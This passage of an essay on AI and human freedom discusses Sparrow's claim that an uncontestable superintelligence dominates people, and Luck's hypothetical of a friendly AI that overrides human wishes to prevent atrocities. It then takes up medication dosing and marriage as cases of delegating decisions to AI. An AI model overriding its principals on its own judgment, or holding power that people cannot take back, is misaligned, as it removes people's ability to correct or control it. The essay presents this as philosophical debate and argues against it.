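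Sparrow concludes that a superintelligent AI would make people unfree even if it asked them what they wanted, always did it, and never interfered with them. Citizens are free under a government because they can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it, and he doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence. For people to be free, the AI would have to be incapable of acting against them. A guarantee that it would never want to harm them wouldn't be enough, because they would still depend on what it wanted.

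Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that people should want as much freedom as they can have while someone is still able to stop them from doing terrible things. He imagines a future in which humanity grows decadent and sets out to destroy or dominate all other sentient life. A friendly AI would prevent this atrocity, but only if it could act against human wishes. A future with such an AI is better, even though the AI dominates people in it.

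The victims in Luck's example aren't human, but they could be. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* points out that people find it easy to ignore the suffering of strangers. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them young children. A parent who has lost a child to it could fairly ask why other people's independence from a superior should count for more than her child's life. Sparrow himself allows that people might in some circumstances be right to agree to become an AI's pets, though he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular.

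This reply rebuts the claim that domination is always the worse outcome, but it doesn't show that people must accept domination to get the benefits. An AI system can help develop a malaria vaccine without the power to overrule anyone. Where that power is necessary, people would need to know beforehand that they were giving it to the right kind of agent, because they couldn't take it back. Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would qualify. To find out, people would need the same competence and independent judgement that auditors need to confirm a system's reliability.

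### The dose and the marriage

Most choices between getting a better result and deciding for oneself have much lower stakes. How much worse a result is worth accepting depends on the purpose of the decision, so the premium found in the lottery experiments is of little help in judging this.

Suppose an AI system picks the right dose of a blood thinner 98% of the time, and a patient who works it out herself is right 80% of the time. If she insists on her own figure, her risk of a wrong dose rises by 18 percentage points. She gets almost nothing in return, because the right dose doesn't depend on who picks it, and few people express who they are through their choice of dose.

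The patient still has to decide what the treatment should aim for. With a painkiller, for instance, she may prefer more pain and a clearer head, and the system can't learn that preference from a blood test. She can set the aim and leave the dose to the system, much as a passenger in a driverless taxi gives a destination but not the route. *Agency in humans and AI* (2026) notes that this kind of delegation reduces human control over the means. Giving up that control is usually worthwhile when the system is only choosing a dose.

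Marriage is different because love is itself a reason to marry someone, not just evidence about how the marriage will go. Suppose a system predicts that a woman has a 70% chance of a happy marriage with one man and a 60% chance with another, whom she loves. She can reasonably choose the second. A husband who asks why his wife married him probably won't want the answer to be that a system predicted they would be happy.

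Even here, there is a limit to the loss she should accept. If her chance with the man she loves is 10% because he has been violent to every previous partner, she would be unwise to ignore that. An assistant that knows this should warn her but still leave the choice to her.

People also make decisions whose results fall on someone else. If a radiologist rejects a better system's advice because she values her own judgement, her patient bears the risk of a missed cancer. Likewise, a father who works out his daughter's medicine dose himself puts her at risk if he gets it wrong. Both may have good reasons to check the system, but wanting to decide for themselves isn't one of them, because someone who accepts a worse result in order to run her own life should be the person who has to live with it.
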